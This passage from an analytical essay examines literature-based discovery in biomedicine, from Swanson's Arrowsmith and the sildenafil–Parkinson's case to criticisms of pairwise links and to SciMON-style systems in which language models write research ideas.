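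The sources for this link are quick to check. Arrowsmith took three minutes or less to produce a list of B terms. The link from sildenafil to cyclic GMP is basic pharmacology, because the drug blocks an enzyme that breaks cyclic GMP down. The link from cyclic GMP to Parkinson's needs more reading, because a molecule that protects one kind of nerve cell may not protect the cells that die in the disease. A specialist could still read the main abstracts in an afternoon.

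Novelty is much harder to settle. Goudreau searched PubMed for sildenafil and Parkinson's disease and found no earlier studies. But Zesiewicz, Helal and Hauser (2000) had already published a paper on treating erectile dysfunction in men with Parkinson's, with both terms in its title. Their paper didn't anticipate Goudreau's idea, but a program that deletes every pair already mentioned together in PubMed would have discarded sildenafil because of it, as it would have discarded magnesium for migraine.

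The same rule would miss a document that states the idea outright. The patent *Use of cyclic GMP-specific phosphodiesterase inhibitors for treatment of Parkinson's Disease*, which goes back to applications filed in 2000 and 2001, covers using drugs like sildenafil to slow the disease or relieve its symptoms. It also mentions a patient whose symptoms improved on sildenafil. PubMed doesn't index patents, so a search there wouldn't find it. It's debatable whether a patent with one patient's experience counts as an earlier discovery, and a computer can't settle that by counting records.

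An earlier paper can also be useful, although it means the link is not new. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson turned to pairs of subjects that share only a few papers, because those papers may contain a good but forgotten hypothesis, perhaps with a preliminary test. *IBDDB* describes a program that suggested a role for lipid metabolism in pyoderma gangrenosum, a disease that causes painful skin ulcers. A PubMed search found one article on both, which reported disordered lipid metabolism in 10.8% of patients. The developers took this as support for their hypothesis, but if it does support it, someone had already published the connection. The evidence is also weak, because 10.8% may be no higher than in other people of the same age.

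Janis, Brennan and colleagues (2008), a team that included Goudreau, tested the link in mice. This was presumably the work Pfizer had funded. They gave the mice repeated doses of MPTP, a toxin that kills the dopamine-producing cells lost in Parkinson's. Separate groups received sildenafil before, with or after the toxin. The researchers then measured dopamine in the brain and counted the surviving cells. Sildenafil did not protect the mice in any group, but it did no harm either.

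Sildenafil raises cyclic GMP, and cyclic GMP may well protect some nerve cells, yet the drug didn't protect these mice. Goudreau couldn't have foreseen this even by checking every source perfectly. But one negative experiment doesn't settle every version of the link. Lorenc-Koci, Kamińska and colleagues (2024) were still studying sildenafil in rats, combined with the standard Parkinson's drug levodopa. They looked at movement and brain chemistry, so sildenafil might help with symptoms even if it can't keep cells alive.

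An LBD system's output is usually verifiable only in the sense that a user can check the sources. This is still valuable, because the user can reject a bad suggestion before spending money on it.

### Links that reached the laboratory or the clinic

Few predictions got as far as sildenafil. Baek, Lee and colleagues noted in *Enriching plausible new hypothesis generation in PubMed* (2017) that LBD studies usually came without clinical confirmation. In the exceptions, people did much of the choosing.

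**Chlorpromazine and enlarged hearts.** Wren, Bekeredjian and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge discovery by automated identification and ranking of implicit relationships*, built a co-occurrence network from 12 million MEDLINE records and searched it for compounds that might affect cardiac hypertrophy, a harmful enlargement of heart muscle cells. The condition had direct links to 2,102 concepts and indirect links to another 19,718, together about 97% of the network, so an indirect link alone was almost no evidence of a real relationship. The program therefore counted the B terms each compound shared with hypertrophy and compared that count with the number expected by chance, given how many links the concepts had.

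Chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, ranked third among the 20 compounds that shared the most B terms with hypertrophy, with about 3.3 times as many shared terms as expected. The researchers themselves passed over the top two: endotoxin, because this class of substances was already known to affect the heart, and morphine, because it would have made the mice sleepy and reduced their eating. The list also included acetone and methanol, so a laboratory could hardly have worked through it without a pharmacologist's help.

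Wren and colleagues gave 18 mice a drug that enlarges the heart, and eight of them also received chlorpromazine. The weight of the left ventricle, estimated by ultrasound, rose by an average of 11% in the chlorpromazine group and 51% in the other ten mice. The researchers wrote that all four measures improved significantly, but they reported the p-value for the fourth only as "less than 0.12". They also used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values and leave only ventricle weight below 0.05.

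The result of this small experiment is promising, but it gives little support to the reasoning that led to the test. One reason to expect a benefit was that chlorpromazine blocks alpha receptors, but the drug used to enlarge the hearts acts on beta receptors. The researchers called the result surprising and suggested several explanations, including a change in fluid in the heart muscle. They didn't test any low-ranked compounds, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking did better than a pharmacologist choosing drugs from a random list.

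**Thalidomide and hepatitis C.** In Weeber and colleagues' thalidomide study, the software listed immunological concepts that appeared in the same sentence as the drug. Interleukin-12, an immune signalling protein, was seventh on the list. According to *Anni 2.0*, the team used this protein to identify a process that thalidomide affects, then had the program find diseases associated with that process and remove those already linked to the drug. People shortened the list of diseases further before the medical expert made the final choice.

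*Anni 2.0* refers to later experimental evidence that appears to support the suggestion that thalidomide could treat hepatitis C. This doesn't show that the experimenters got the idea from Weeber's team. Thalidomide never became a standard treatment for hepatitis C. It causes severe birth defects, and antiviral drugs introduced in the 2010s cure most people with the disease, so there is little reason to use thalidomide now even if it works.

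In *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes*, Henry, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021) measured which small molecules in the blood changed around cardiac arrest and resuscitation, then used LBD to find diseases linked to those molecules. One strong result was fish eye disease, in which people lack normal activity of an enzyme called LCAT. The researchers reasoned that reducing LCAT activity might leave more omega-3 fatty acids in the blood and help patients survive, and proposed LCAT as a drug target.

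They then gave rats omega-3 and vitamin C after cardiac arrest, which improved heart function and survival. The experiment supports omega-3 as a treatment, but earlier studies had also suggested that omega-3 protects against cardiac arrest. The role of LCAT was the least expected part of the hypothesis, and nobody tested it. The rats received nothing aimed at the enzyme, so they could have improved even if it were irrelevant.

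**Proteins in cancer and ALS.** Two projects involving IBM ranked proteins by how closely the text about them resembled text about proteins with a known role. In *Automated Hypothesis Generation Based on Mining Scientific Literature*, Spangler and colleagues (2014) looked for kinases that act on the tumour suppressor p53. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Biologists then tested highly ranked kinases in the laboratory and in 2018 reported six likely p53 kinases. They studied one, NEK2, in detail and found that it attached phosphate to p53 and inhibited it.

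The other project used IBM's Watson software to study ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bakkar and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research*, gave Watson a set of RNA-binding proteins already known to be altered in ALS and had it rank the rest of the roughly 1,500 in the human genome. They examined the top ten in patients' tissue and in cells grown from patients, and five showed significant changes. Judging that result requires knowing how often a randomly chosen RNA-binding protein is altered in ALS. A changed protein may also be a result of the disease rather than a cause.

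Both projects had clear laboratory results, and a protein is much quicker to test than a treatment. But the rankings came from similarities in text, so biologists had no simple chain of an A–B paper and a B–C paper to check before testing.

The best clinical evidence for a predicted link comes from baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. In late January 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI looked for a drug that might both hinder the new coronavirus and calm the inflammation it causes. According to Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), they used knowledge graphs and machine learning to narrow 378 candidates to six within two days. They chose baricitinib for its safety record and because it binds strongly to AAK1, a protein that helps regulate how viruses and other material enter cells.

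US regulators authorised baricitinib for emergency use that November. The benefit in the ACTT-2 trial was modest, although Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, describes the result as a large positive effect. The trial's 1,033 hospital patients all received the antiviral remdesivir, and the median recovery time was seven days with baricitinib and eight without it. Fewer patients died in the baricitinib group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that 12% of patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given usual care.

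Baricitinib therefore helps people with severe COVID-19, and BenevolentAI's researchers proposed it very early. The trials don't show that AAK1 plays any part in the benefit. Baricitinib was already known to reduce inflammation, and dexamethasone, a steroid that also reduces inflammation, lowered deaths too. Doctors might well have tried baricitinib without the software, though probably later.

### Neuroscientists try Arrowsmith

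People who had built the software or worked closely with its builders arranged most of these tests. In 2001, Smalheiser's group began a five-year project with several neuroscience laboratories to find out whether other scientists would use LBD in their daily work. The eight field testers were two graduate students, three postdoctoral researchers, a staff scientist and two laboratory heads, one of them Smalheiser. They chose their own searches and recorded them in electronic notebooks, and a project manager phoned them every week.

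Some of the searches influenced research. Andrew Talk, a postdoctoral researcher, wondered how theta rhythm, a pattern of electrical brain activity, might be connected to the growth of new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. No article mentioned both. Arrowsmith's B terms included REM sleep, which led him to predict that depriving rats of REM sleep would slow the growth of new cells. He also noticed a finding that seemed to suggest the opposite. He submitted a plan for the experiment but lacked the resources to run it immediately. Other researchers later reported that sleep deprivation reduces cell growth in the hippocampus, although the effect was not specific to REM sleep.

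Diana Price, another postdoctoral researcher, used Arrowsmith to ask whether changes in a glutamate receptor might help Lewy bodies form. These are the clumps of protein found in the brains of people with Parkinson's. She decided from the B terms that the idea was worth an experiment. She found more of the receptor in the brains of mice bred to develop such clumps, which is consistent with her idea but doesn't show that the receptor causes them.

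Anecdotes like these can't show how often Arrowsmith helps. The testers were co-authors of the paper, and Smalheiser and colleagues say they didn't try to measure the program's performance. They report a little over 125 searches. Searches began in earnest in 2002, so each tester ran roughly four a year, even with workshops and weekly phone calls to encourage them.

The testers also used Arrowsmith differently than its developers had imagined, to look for quick answers to specific questions. Heads of laboratories and people writing grant proposals used it to assess hypotheses. Graduate students mostly didn't, because they felt their job was to carry out experiments within their supervisors' plan. A student who found an exciting link to another field had little power to pursue it.

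### Few users and little credit

Outside the trial, there is little sign of regular use. In their OECD essay, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main LBD groups and a few others. They found 1,928 publications on the subject, or about 77 for each hypothesis. They say that LBD or bioinformatics specialists did most of the published analyses, but also mention several independent biomedical researchers who used Arrowsmith in their own work. Smalheiser has called it the field's "dirty little secret" that only about 20 papers credited an LBD system with helping to produce a finding.

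Swanson had evidence that later medical authors had read his hypotheses, but they seldom cited them, so citations are an imperfect measure of his influence. In 1997 Mark Spasser studied who was citing Swanson's work on undiscovered public knowledge and found that it had stayed largely within information science. In 2010 Cohen and colleagues still described the work as well received among information scientists but not widely adopted by biomedical researchers.

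### Why didn't more scientists use it?

The field trial gives little support to the idea that distrust of software kept scientists from using the predicted links. The testers used complicated instruments every day and were willing to plan experiments around a B term once they had read the papers behind it. They had agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to the software than most scientists. Still, a scientist has to try a program before deciding not to trust it, and most biomedical researchers probably never tried one.

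Poor maintenance better explains why some tools were little used. Swanson changed his Arrowsmith website so often that the Chicago team had trouble keeping a stable connection to it and eventually built a separate one. IBM stopped selling Watson for Drug Discovery in 2019. The OECD essay recommends tools that run on the web with up-to-date papers, because a biologist can't do much with archived code. But the Chicago version of Arrowsmith didn't become a common tool even though it was free, fast and available for many years.

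Weak evaluation can't have encouraged biologists to use these programs, since nobody could tell them how often an hour with one would produce something useful. I doubt it was the deciding factor, though.

 Scientists adopted PubMed without studying its precision and recall, because they could see that it helped them every day.

Unreported use must account for part of the gap. Researchers rarely credit PubMed or Google for an idea, and by the time a paper appears, the search that prompted it may seem too minor to mention. The abstract of the sildenafil study, for instance, doesn't mention Arrowsmith. But if closely supported volunteers ran only about four searches a year, heavy unreported use by everyone else is unlikely.

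The surplus of hypotheses, which had led Smalheiser to prefer closed discovery, explains more. Talk had a good hypothesis but no resources to test it, and the graduate students had no authority to follow up theirs. Software that supplies more ideas doesn't give people in their position the money, time or permission they lack.

Most scientists may also need this kind of search too rarely to learn a special tool for it. Smalheiser and colleagues note in their OECD essay that biomedical courses don't teach students to search systematically for hypotheses, and that LBD developers mostly present their work to other informatics specialists. They suggest that biologists work with an LBD consultant, as they already do with statisticians. This would suit a scientist who has a question for Arrowsmith every three months, if the laboratory can afford to test the answer.

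## Why could these systems not form a research idea?

Suppose a program puts the pair "magnesium, migraine" at the top of its list, and a headache specialist believes the link is real. The specialist still can't plan a study, because the pair doesn't describe one. A usable idea might be that 600 mg of magnesium a day for 12 weeks will prevent more attacks than a placebo in adults who have at least three migraines a month, because magnesium inhibits spreading depression. It would also need to include a reason to fund the trial.

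| What the pair leaves out | One way to fill it in | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 600 mg a day by mouth, as a citrate | Patients absorb too little, or get diarrhoea and stop |
| Patients | Adults with at least three attacks a month | Some patients have too few attacks to show a reduction |
| Mechanism | Magnesium inhibits spreading depression | If the trial fails, nobody knows what to check |
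| Comparison | Placebo | Patients improve anyway, and magnesium gets the credit |
| Reason to care | Many patients can't tolerate the existing drugs | The answer changes nobody's treatment |

The two placebo-controlled trials from 1996 show how much the details can matter. Peikert's patients took 24 millimoles of magnesium a day as a citrate and had fewer attacks. Pfaffenrath's patients took 20 millimoles as an aspartate and did no better than with placebo. The difference might be due to the compound, the choice of patients, or chance. A program that stores only pairs of concepts records both trials as "magnesium, migraine" and discards the details needed to find out why their results differed.

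A single pair of concepts also covers many possible studies. With ten combinations of dose and compound, 20 patient groups, five comparisons and ten outcomes, there are 10,000 ways to study magnesium and migraine. Most would be pointless, and choosing a good one is a large part of a researcher's skill.

In fairness, Swanson and Smalheiser left it to the reader to form the research idea. That worked for magnesium, but it works less well when the reader doesn't know one of the two fields, which is the situation they designed LBD for.

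### The charge against pairs

Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) turned this gap into a general criticism of LBD in *SCIMON*, which introduced a system that takes a description of a research problem and writes out an idea. They argued that predicting links between pairs of concepts limits the "expressivity" of hypotheses, meaning the range of ideas the format can state. They said it also omits what scientists reason with: where they would apply an idea, what requirements and constraints it has to meet, and why they want it.

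Two 2025 surveys, *LLM4SR* by Luo, Yang and colleagues and another by Kastrin and colleagues, repeat the criticism that classic LBD predicts only pairwise relations and fails to model the context human scientists consider. Their wording is so similar that the surveys are better evidence that the criticism has become standard than that it is correct.

Kastrin and colleagues mistakenly reverse the directions in their account of the fish oil discovery, linking Raynaud's disease to *low* blood viscosity and fish oil to *high* viscosity. A co-occurrence program would produce the same A, B and C from this account as from the correct one, because a pair of concepts doesn't record the direction of the link.

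This criticism is a little too broad, because programs that used semantic predications also gave the relation between the two concepts. But they still left out the dose and the patients, so most of the criticism still applies.

Wang and colleagues also criticise earlier work for not focusing on optimising novelty. Most LBD programs delete every pair of concepts already in print, but a new idea can concern a known pair. For example, nearly everything that headache researchers still want to know about magnesium, such as which patients respond, concerns a pair that a strict novelty filter would remove. The filter therefore excludes most ordinary research, which consists of better questions about known links.

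### When context changes the meaning

Missing context can make a suggestion vague. In *Contexts and contradictions*, a 2022 review of methods for finding new uses for existing drugs, Daniel Sosa and Russ Altman argued that missing context can also make the inference wrong. A drug may affect a protein in one tissue but not in another, or only at a concentration that patients never reach. If a program drops those conditions, it can join two true statements that don't apply to the same situation.

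For example, the breast cancer drug tamoxifen blocks the estrogen receptor in breast tissue but partly activates it in the lining of the uterus. A program could extract "tamoxifen INHIBITS estrogen receptor" from breast cancer papers, and extract from other papers that the receptor's activity promotes cancer of the uterine lining. The discovery pattern that picks out fish oil for Raynaud's would then suggest tamoxifen to prevent uterine cancer, although the drug raises the risk.

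Papers on the uterus would give the program the opposite statement, that tamoxifen activates the receptor. Sosa and Altman point out that such contradictions can arise because the extraction left out the context, or because the findings really conflict. If the context is missing, the program should keep both statements and attach a tissue to each, but if the findings conflict, someone has to decide which to believe. Someone using a graph without contexts cannot tell which problem it has.

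The same difficulty affects Swanson's main argument about magnesium. A finding that magnesium inhibits spreading depression in brain tissue bathed in a magnesium solution doesn't show that a tablet would get enough magnesium into a patient's brain.

In *A context-based ABC model for literature-based discovery*, Kim and Song (2019) attribute the many irrelevant paths that co-occurrence programs produce to the same omission. They propose a version of the ABC model that considers biological context when selecting paths. This can shorten the list an expert has to read, but each result is still a path between named concepts and doesn't specify the conditions of a study.

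### Incremental ideas, surprising ideas and analogies

Smalheiser had made a separate criticism in a 2012 article, *Beyond the ABCs*. He thought the field had relied too heavily on the ABC model and ranked its results by the wrong standards, though he didn't think the model itself was wrong. Ranking by similarity brings up incremental ideas, as Gordon and Dumais's list of heart drugs for Raynaud's had shown. Ranking by probability puts surprising ideas near the bottom, even when they are the most valuable.

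Suppose one idea has a 50% chance of being right and would be worth 1 unit if it were, while another has a 2% chance and would be worth 100. Their expected values are 0.5 and 2, so a laboratory that can tolerate the risk should prefer the second, but a ranking by probability puts the first far ahead. To do better, a program would need an estimate of how much each idea matters. Smalheiser called for measures of interestingness that could suit different kinds of research.

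Some evidence links surprise to importance. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023) describes a model that estimates how likely different combinations of subject headings, and of cited journals, are to appear in a paper. The biomedical analysis covers about 10 million MEDLINE papers. Papers with combinations that were unlikely under the model were more often among the most heavily cited.

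But all those papers had been published. Authors, referees and editors had already rejected many improbable combinations that were bad, and an LBD program would have to filter those out itself. Ranking the least likely pairs first would fill the list with nonsense, so the study supports Smalheiser's complaint about ranking but doesn't provide an alternative ranking method.

He also objected that many discoveries rest on analogy, which a shared B term can't express. His example was the idea that RNA interference might play a part in memory. In RNA interference, double-stranded RNA causes a cell to silence a gene with a matching sequence. Smalheiser, Hari Manev and Erminio Costa proposed the connection in a 2001 article and asked in its title whether McConnell had been on the right track. James McConnell, a psychologist, had reported in the 1960s that flatworms learned faster after eating trained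 ones, a result that other laboratories had trouble repeating.

Smalheiser described four weak similarities behind the idea that RNA interference might be connected with memory, and said the similarities mattered only in combination. The biology offers parallels of this kind. RNA interference can keep a gene silent long after the RNA that started it is gone, as a memory outlasts an experience, and in some worms, eating double-stranded RNA is enough to trigger it. Neither fact alone is a reason to connect RNA interference with memory, since scars and drug tolerance also outlast their causes.

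Four weak reasons can together make an idea worth pursuing. As a rough illustration, suppose the odds that the idea is right start at 1 to 100, and each similarity doubles them. This assumes that the four similarities are independent, which they may not be. One similarity raises the probability from about 1% to 2%, which is too low to act on. All four raise the odds to 16 to 100, or about 14%, which is high enough to justify an article and perhaps an experiment.

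Some LBD programs could add up weak signals too. Lindsay and Gordon finally got magnesium onto their list by pooling results from 12 literatures. But these programs counted the same word in different places. An article on gene silencing and one on memory may both describe an effect that persists but share no informative words. A program that filters B terms one at a time would then have no shared term to count, so someone has to notice that the two descriptions match.

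Later research found that microRNAs, which use much of the same cellular machinery as RNA interference, help regulate the connections between nerve cells. The 2001 proposal therefore seems to have been on the right track, but the finding doesn't vindicate McConnell's worm experiments or show that RNA stores memories.

### Attempts to widen the method

Researchers knew about many of these limits and tried to overcome them. The most direct way to add a mechanism was to allow longer chains. *Connecting the Dots between PubMed Abstracts* (2012) describes a program that takes a starting paper and an end paper with little in common and looks for a chain of papers between them, each similar to the next. This gives the user something closer to a story than a single B term. In one test, the program recovered a known association in cancer research from earlier papers.

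A chain of similar papers can drift from topic to topic, so that each step makes sense but the whole chain explains nothing. The program's developers added filters to keep the stories coherent. The user also has to supply both ends of the chain, as in closed discovery.

*Context-driven automatic subgraph creation for literature-based discovery* (Cameron, Kavuluru and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that groups many chains instead of following one. Given A and C, the program collects every MEDLINE article that mentions either concept and joins the extracted predications into paths between the two. It then clusters paths whose source articles have related MeSH headings. For fish oil and Raynaud's, one cluster could contain paths about clotting and another could contain paths about narrowing blood vessels. The program automated much of the work that Cameron's group had done partly by hand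 in 2013.

The clusters helped to rediscover eight of nine known discoveries, directly or indirectly, and the user could trace each statement to its article. No other system got much further towards recovering a mechanism automatically. But "context" here means a theme, such as cellular activity or drug treatment, and a cluster about drug treatment doesn't give the dose or identify the patients. The nine test cases also had published answers that the researchers could recognise.

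For analogies, Cohen, Rindflesch and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering discovery patterns with predication-based Semantic Indexing*, represented concepts and relations as long lists of numbers that a program can combine and take apart. The principle is easiest to see with short lists of 0s and 1s. To combine two lists, write 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. Suppose INHIBITS is 0110, CAUSES is 1100 and some substance B is 1011:

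- A drug that inhibits B gets INHIBITS combined with B, which is 1101.
- A disease that B causes gets CAUSES combined with B, which is 0111.
- Combining the drug's list with the disease's list gives 1010.

INHIBITS combined with CAUSES is also 1010, because B appears twice and cancels out. The program has recovered the pattern "the drug inhibits something that causes the disease" without being given the intermediate concept. It can then search for other drugs that are related to other diseases in the same way. Real lists have thousands of entries and combine many statements, so the match is approximate.

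Cohen and colleagues learned such patterns from known treatments and used them to search for treatments of diseases they had held back. The patterns recovered more of these treatments than a method based on co-occurrence did. This was progress, because Hristovski's team had written its discovery patterns by hand. But the method covers only analogies between relations that SemRep can extract, such as "drug X relates to disease Y as drug V relates to disease W". It does not cover the parallel between a silenced gene and a memory. Preiss and colleagues similarly cautioned that discovery patterns in general work with restricted concepts and well-defined relations, and that it is unclear whether they extend to open-ended problems.

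Researchers in Slovenia, among them Nada Lavrač and Bojan Cestnik, looked for terms that bridge two distant domains. They borrowed an idea from the writer Arthur Koestler, who thought creativity came from joining two frames of thought that people normally keep apart. Their program CrossBee uses several measures to score every term that two literatures share, combines the measures by voting, and displays documents from both literatures for the user to compare. They tested it on magnesium and migraine and on a later case linking autism with the protein calcineurin. A better list of B terms reduces the reading, but the method is still closed discovery with a new ranking, and the user has to work out what the link means.

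### Looking for what is missing

Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017), in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, dropped the B term and looked for surprising absences inside a single field. They defined a gap as two MeSH headings that should appear together in at least ten of the field's papers by chance, but appear together in none. The expected number is

n₁ × n₂ / N

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers with each heading and N is the number of papers in the field. In a field of 20,000 papers, headings with 400 and 600 papers should share 12. If the headings were independent, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 160,000, so something must be keeping them apart.

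They examined 20 fields, ten diseases and ten biological processes, using papers up to the end of 2005. The fields had 261 gaps each on average. Over the next five years, researchers filled an average of 30.7% of the gaps in each field, or 25% of all 5,221 taken together. The gaps had several quite different causes:

| Cause of the gap | Example | Gaps meeting the criteria | Filled within five years |
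|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing rules | "Fatal outcome" (one person) and "mortality" (a population) | 3 | Not reported |
| No meaningful connection | Assisted suicide and the enzyme thymidine kinase | 862 | 9.3% |
| An obvious next step | Unstable angina and rupture of the heart after a heart attack | 185 | 47.6% |
| Groups that don't communicate | Liver tumours and neurons, in papers on cell death | 45 | 22.2% |

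More than 4,000 gaps met none of these criteria, so the classification covers only about a fifth of them. It is still useful because it separates two kinds of gap that a link predictor tends to confuse. The obvious next steps are pairs that the same scientists already write about in separate papers. They are easy to predict because someone is about to study them. The gaps in communication are closer to what Swanson was looking for. For example, liver cells and neurons share many biochemical pathways, but nobody filled the gap between them in the five years.

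Peng and colleagues identified gaps in communication partly by a high pR, the score that estimates the share of relevant B terms. A high pR is a reason to examine a pair, but they did not show that these 45 pairs led to better discoveries. Papers that filled a gap of any kind were cited somewhat more than others in the same fields, with an average of 65 citations compared with 52. But none of the nine features they measured helped much to predict which filled gaps would attract the most citations. Together, the features explained only about 16% of the variation in how many papers filled a gap.

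A researcher who gets "liver tumours, neurons" from this tool can ask why nobody in the field has studied the two together, which is a better question than usual. The tool can't answer that question, and it doesn't suggest an experiment. The other extensions added intermediate steps, themes and relations to the pair, and some improved the search considerably, but none specified the patients, dose, comparison and purpose needed to turn "magnesium, migraine" into a study.

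### Was narrowness the price of accuracy?

One explanation is that staying narrow made LBD's predictions easier to evaluate and trace to their sources. A program with a fixed list of concepts can list every possible answer, which a developer needs to calculate recall or an AUC. The output is yes or no, and a later paper either contains the pair or doesn't, so a computer can check millions of predictions without human judges. Because each link has two named ends, the program can also store the papers behind it. *Investigating the role of interleukin-1 beta and glutamate in inflammatory bowel disease* (2018) relies on Semantic MEDLINE, which does this.

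Scoring gets much harder when the output is a full idea. Suppose a program proposes 600 mg of magnesium for adults with frequent migraines, and a later trial gives 400 mg to teenagers and finds a benefit. Judges would have to decide whether the prediction was right, partly right or about something else, and they might disagree. Recall is also undefined, because nobody can list all the good ideas about migraine that the program might have written.

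The opposing explanation is that developers had no better option. No system could reason about doses and patient groups, so developers could not have rejected one to keep a higher AUC. Wang and colleagues present their approach as a response to recent progress in large language models. In their OECD essay, Smalheiser and colleagues likewise looked to machine reading and deep learning to identify assertions in papers and the relationships implicit in them.

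SemRep's precision of 0.69 shows how both explanations can be partly right. Suppose a program also had to extract the dose, the patient group and the comparison, and got each right 70% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four parts would be correct in only 0.69 × 0.7³, or about 24%, of cases. A developer in 2010 would therefore have faced a real trade-off between context and accuracy. With 95% accuracy on each part, all four would be correct in 81% of cases, so how much accuracy was lost by adding context depended on the language technology.

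A program could also propose more detailed ideas that a computer can still score. Doctors often break a clinical question into patients, intervention, comparison and outcome, a scheme called PICO. A program could fill in those four parts from fixed lists, and a computer could check them against later trials and give partial credit. Matches would be rarer, and the test would need more data.

Restricting the output to pairs of concepts made accuracy easier to measure, but the claim that it made the programs more accurate is weaker still. A pair is easier to get right than a full idea mostly because it commits the program to less. Tests of whether the meaning of a relation helps are encouraging for richer systems. In *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, Sosa, Neculae and colleagues (2024) removed information about the meaning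 of relations from biomedical networks. The loss harmed drug predictions more once they had reduced the advantage of highly connected concepts. Programs could apparently do without meaning partly because they could rely on how well connected a concept was.

Tracing a system's output to its sources doesn't require limiting that output to pairs of fixed concepts either. AGATHA kept this limit, yet users couldn't trace its scores to particular papers. Swanson's article on fish oil was a detailed prose argument with directions and mechanisms, and a reader could look up the papers behind each step. Links are traceable when the system records which papers support which claim, and it can do this for sentences as well as pairs. Checking whether a paper supports a complicated sentence takes more work, but this is equally true of sentences written by people.

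Luo and colleagues report that researchers in social science and chemistry, after extensive discussion, could describe most published hypotheses in their fields as new links between existing pieces of knowledge. If so, the basic idea of LBD applies much more widely than its software does, which weakens the case that the ABC model itself was to blame. The evidence is limited because a description made after publication can be very flexible, and it is hard to think of a hypothesis that contains no existing knowledge. Still, it suggests that the systems were limited by using single dictionary concepts as the pieces, rather than by the plan of combining them.

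Weak language technology was one limit on these systems, and the developers' choice of what to predict was another. Stork, Tiddi and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Drug Repurposing in Context via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that developers train most models of this kind to be accurate on known pairs of drugs and diseases, not to find the mechanisms that would support a prediction. Known pairs were plentiful and made a convenient test, so even developers with much better tools had a reason to keep predicting them.

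The strongest remaining part of the trade-off argument is that written hypotheses lack an easy, repeatable way to be scored, and better language technology doesn't solve that problem. Luo and colleagues found that systems which write out hypotheses relied almost entirely on language models or other trained models to judge whether the hypotheses were valid. The exceptions could check against data, a simulation or a mathematical problem whose answers a computer could verify, but testing magnesium in migraine requires a clinical trial.

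Smalheiser's criticism about surprise also applies to better technology, because it concerns the ranking rather than the form of the output. A program that writes excellent paragraphs that specify dose and patients will still put the most predictable ones first if it ranks them by likelihood.

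## What happened when language models wrote ideas instead of links?

If LBD was checkable because it predicted pairs of concepts, a system that writes whole ideas should provide more context but be harder to check. SciMON, which writes an idea from a description of a research problem, was an early test of this. Wang and colleagues posted it in May 2023 and published it in 2024.

### How SciMON worked

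Most of the work dealt with research on language technology, so that people in the team's own field could judge the ideas. Wang and colleagues collected 67,408 papers and used a program to separate the background sentences in each abstract, which describe the problem, from the sentences that describe the solution. SciMON learned from papers published before 2021, and the team tested it on papers from 2022, much as in time-slicing. For each new problem, it works as follows:

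1. It reads the problem description and, optionally, a seed term, which is a word or phrase the idea should focus on.
2. It retrieves "inspirations" from earlier papers. These can be solutions to similar problems, titles of papers cited by the source paper, or neighbours of the seed term in a network of methods and tasks.
3. A language model writes an idea based on the problem and the inspirations.
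4. The program finds the 20 most similar ideas in earlier papers. If any has a cosine similarity above 0.6, the model has to write a new version that differs from it.
5. The program repeats the fourth step until no earlier idea is that close.

The network in the second step consists of pairs such as "method X, used for task Y". SciMON used these pairs as input, whereas earlier LBD programs had offered pairs like them as answers. Its novelty check compares whole sentences instead of deleting every pair already in print, so a new idea about magnesium and migraine could pass.

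But a model can make a sentence less similar to earlier ones just by adding to it. In one example, the task was to find the boundaries between units of speech during live translation. The first idea was a model that predicts pauses. After two revisions, it had become "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", which added two popular techniques, attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The final version is longer and more unusual, but not obviously better.

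### What the raters thought

Six specialists rated the models' ideas for 50 problems. They judged 73% of the ideas from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to be helpful, compared with 33% of those from the older GPT-3.5. The standard was lenient because Wang and colleagues had told the raters not to expect groundbreaking novelty.

In a second study, raters compared GPT-4's ideas with those in the real papers and judged the real idea significantly more technical and novel in 85% of comparisons. In the other 15%, the real idea was ambiguous or lacked context, so the study produced no clear case of GPT-4 matching a published paper. Adding inspirations from the network gave GPT-4's ideas more technical detail in 48% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. In the best version of the system, the novelty check made about 56% of the ideas it revised more novel. GPT-4 still tended to suggest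 generic steps, such as cleaning the data, or combinations of fashionable methods.

In a small biomedical experiment, the team also trained Meditron, a medical language model, on PubMed papers and asked two biochemists to rate its ideas.

| Inspirations given to the model | Rated helpful | Judged better than the real paper's idea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 30% |
| Solutions to similar problems | 80% | 45% |
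| Cited papers | 60% | 50% |
| Neighbours in the network | 50% | 35% |

The inspirations seem to have helped, though the network links, which are closest to classic LBD, helped least. Every figure is a multiple of five, which would fit about 20 ideas per version. With so few ideas, the differences between the three kinds of inspiration could easily be due to chance. It also seems unlikely that a small medical model came much closer to published biochemistry than GPT-4 came to published language research. The biochemists may have judged more generously, or the sentences taken from the real papers may have contained little detail. Wang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

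GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its lack of depth is no longer typical of the best models. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, rated ideas from 0 to 3 on how precisely they identified the obstacle to overcome. Ideas from published papers averaged 2.56, and those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60. The other main models they tested scored lower, and a language model did the rating, but these results are still far from the 85% loss rate of 2023.

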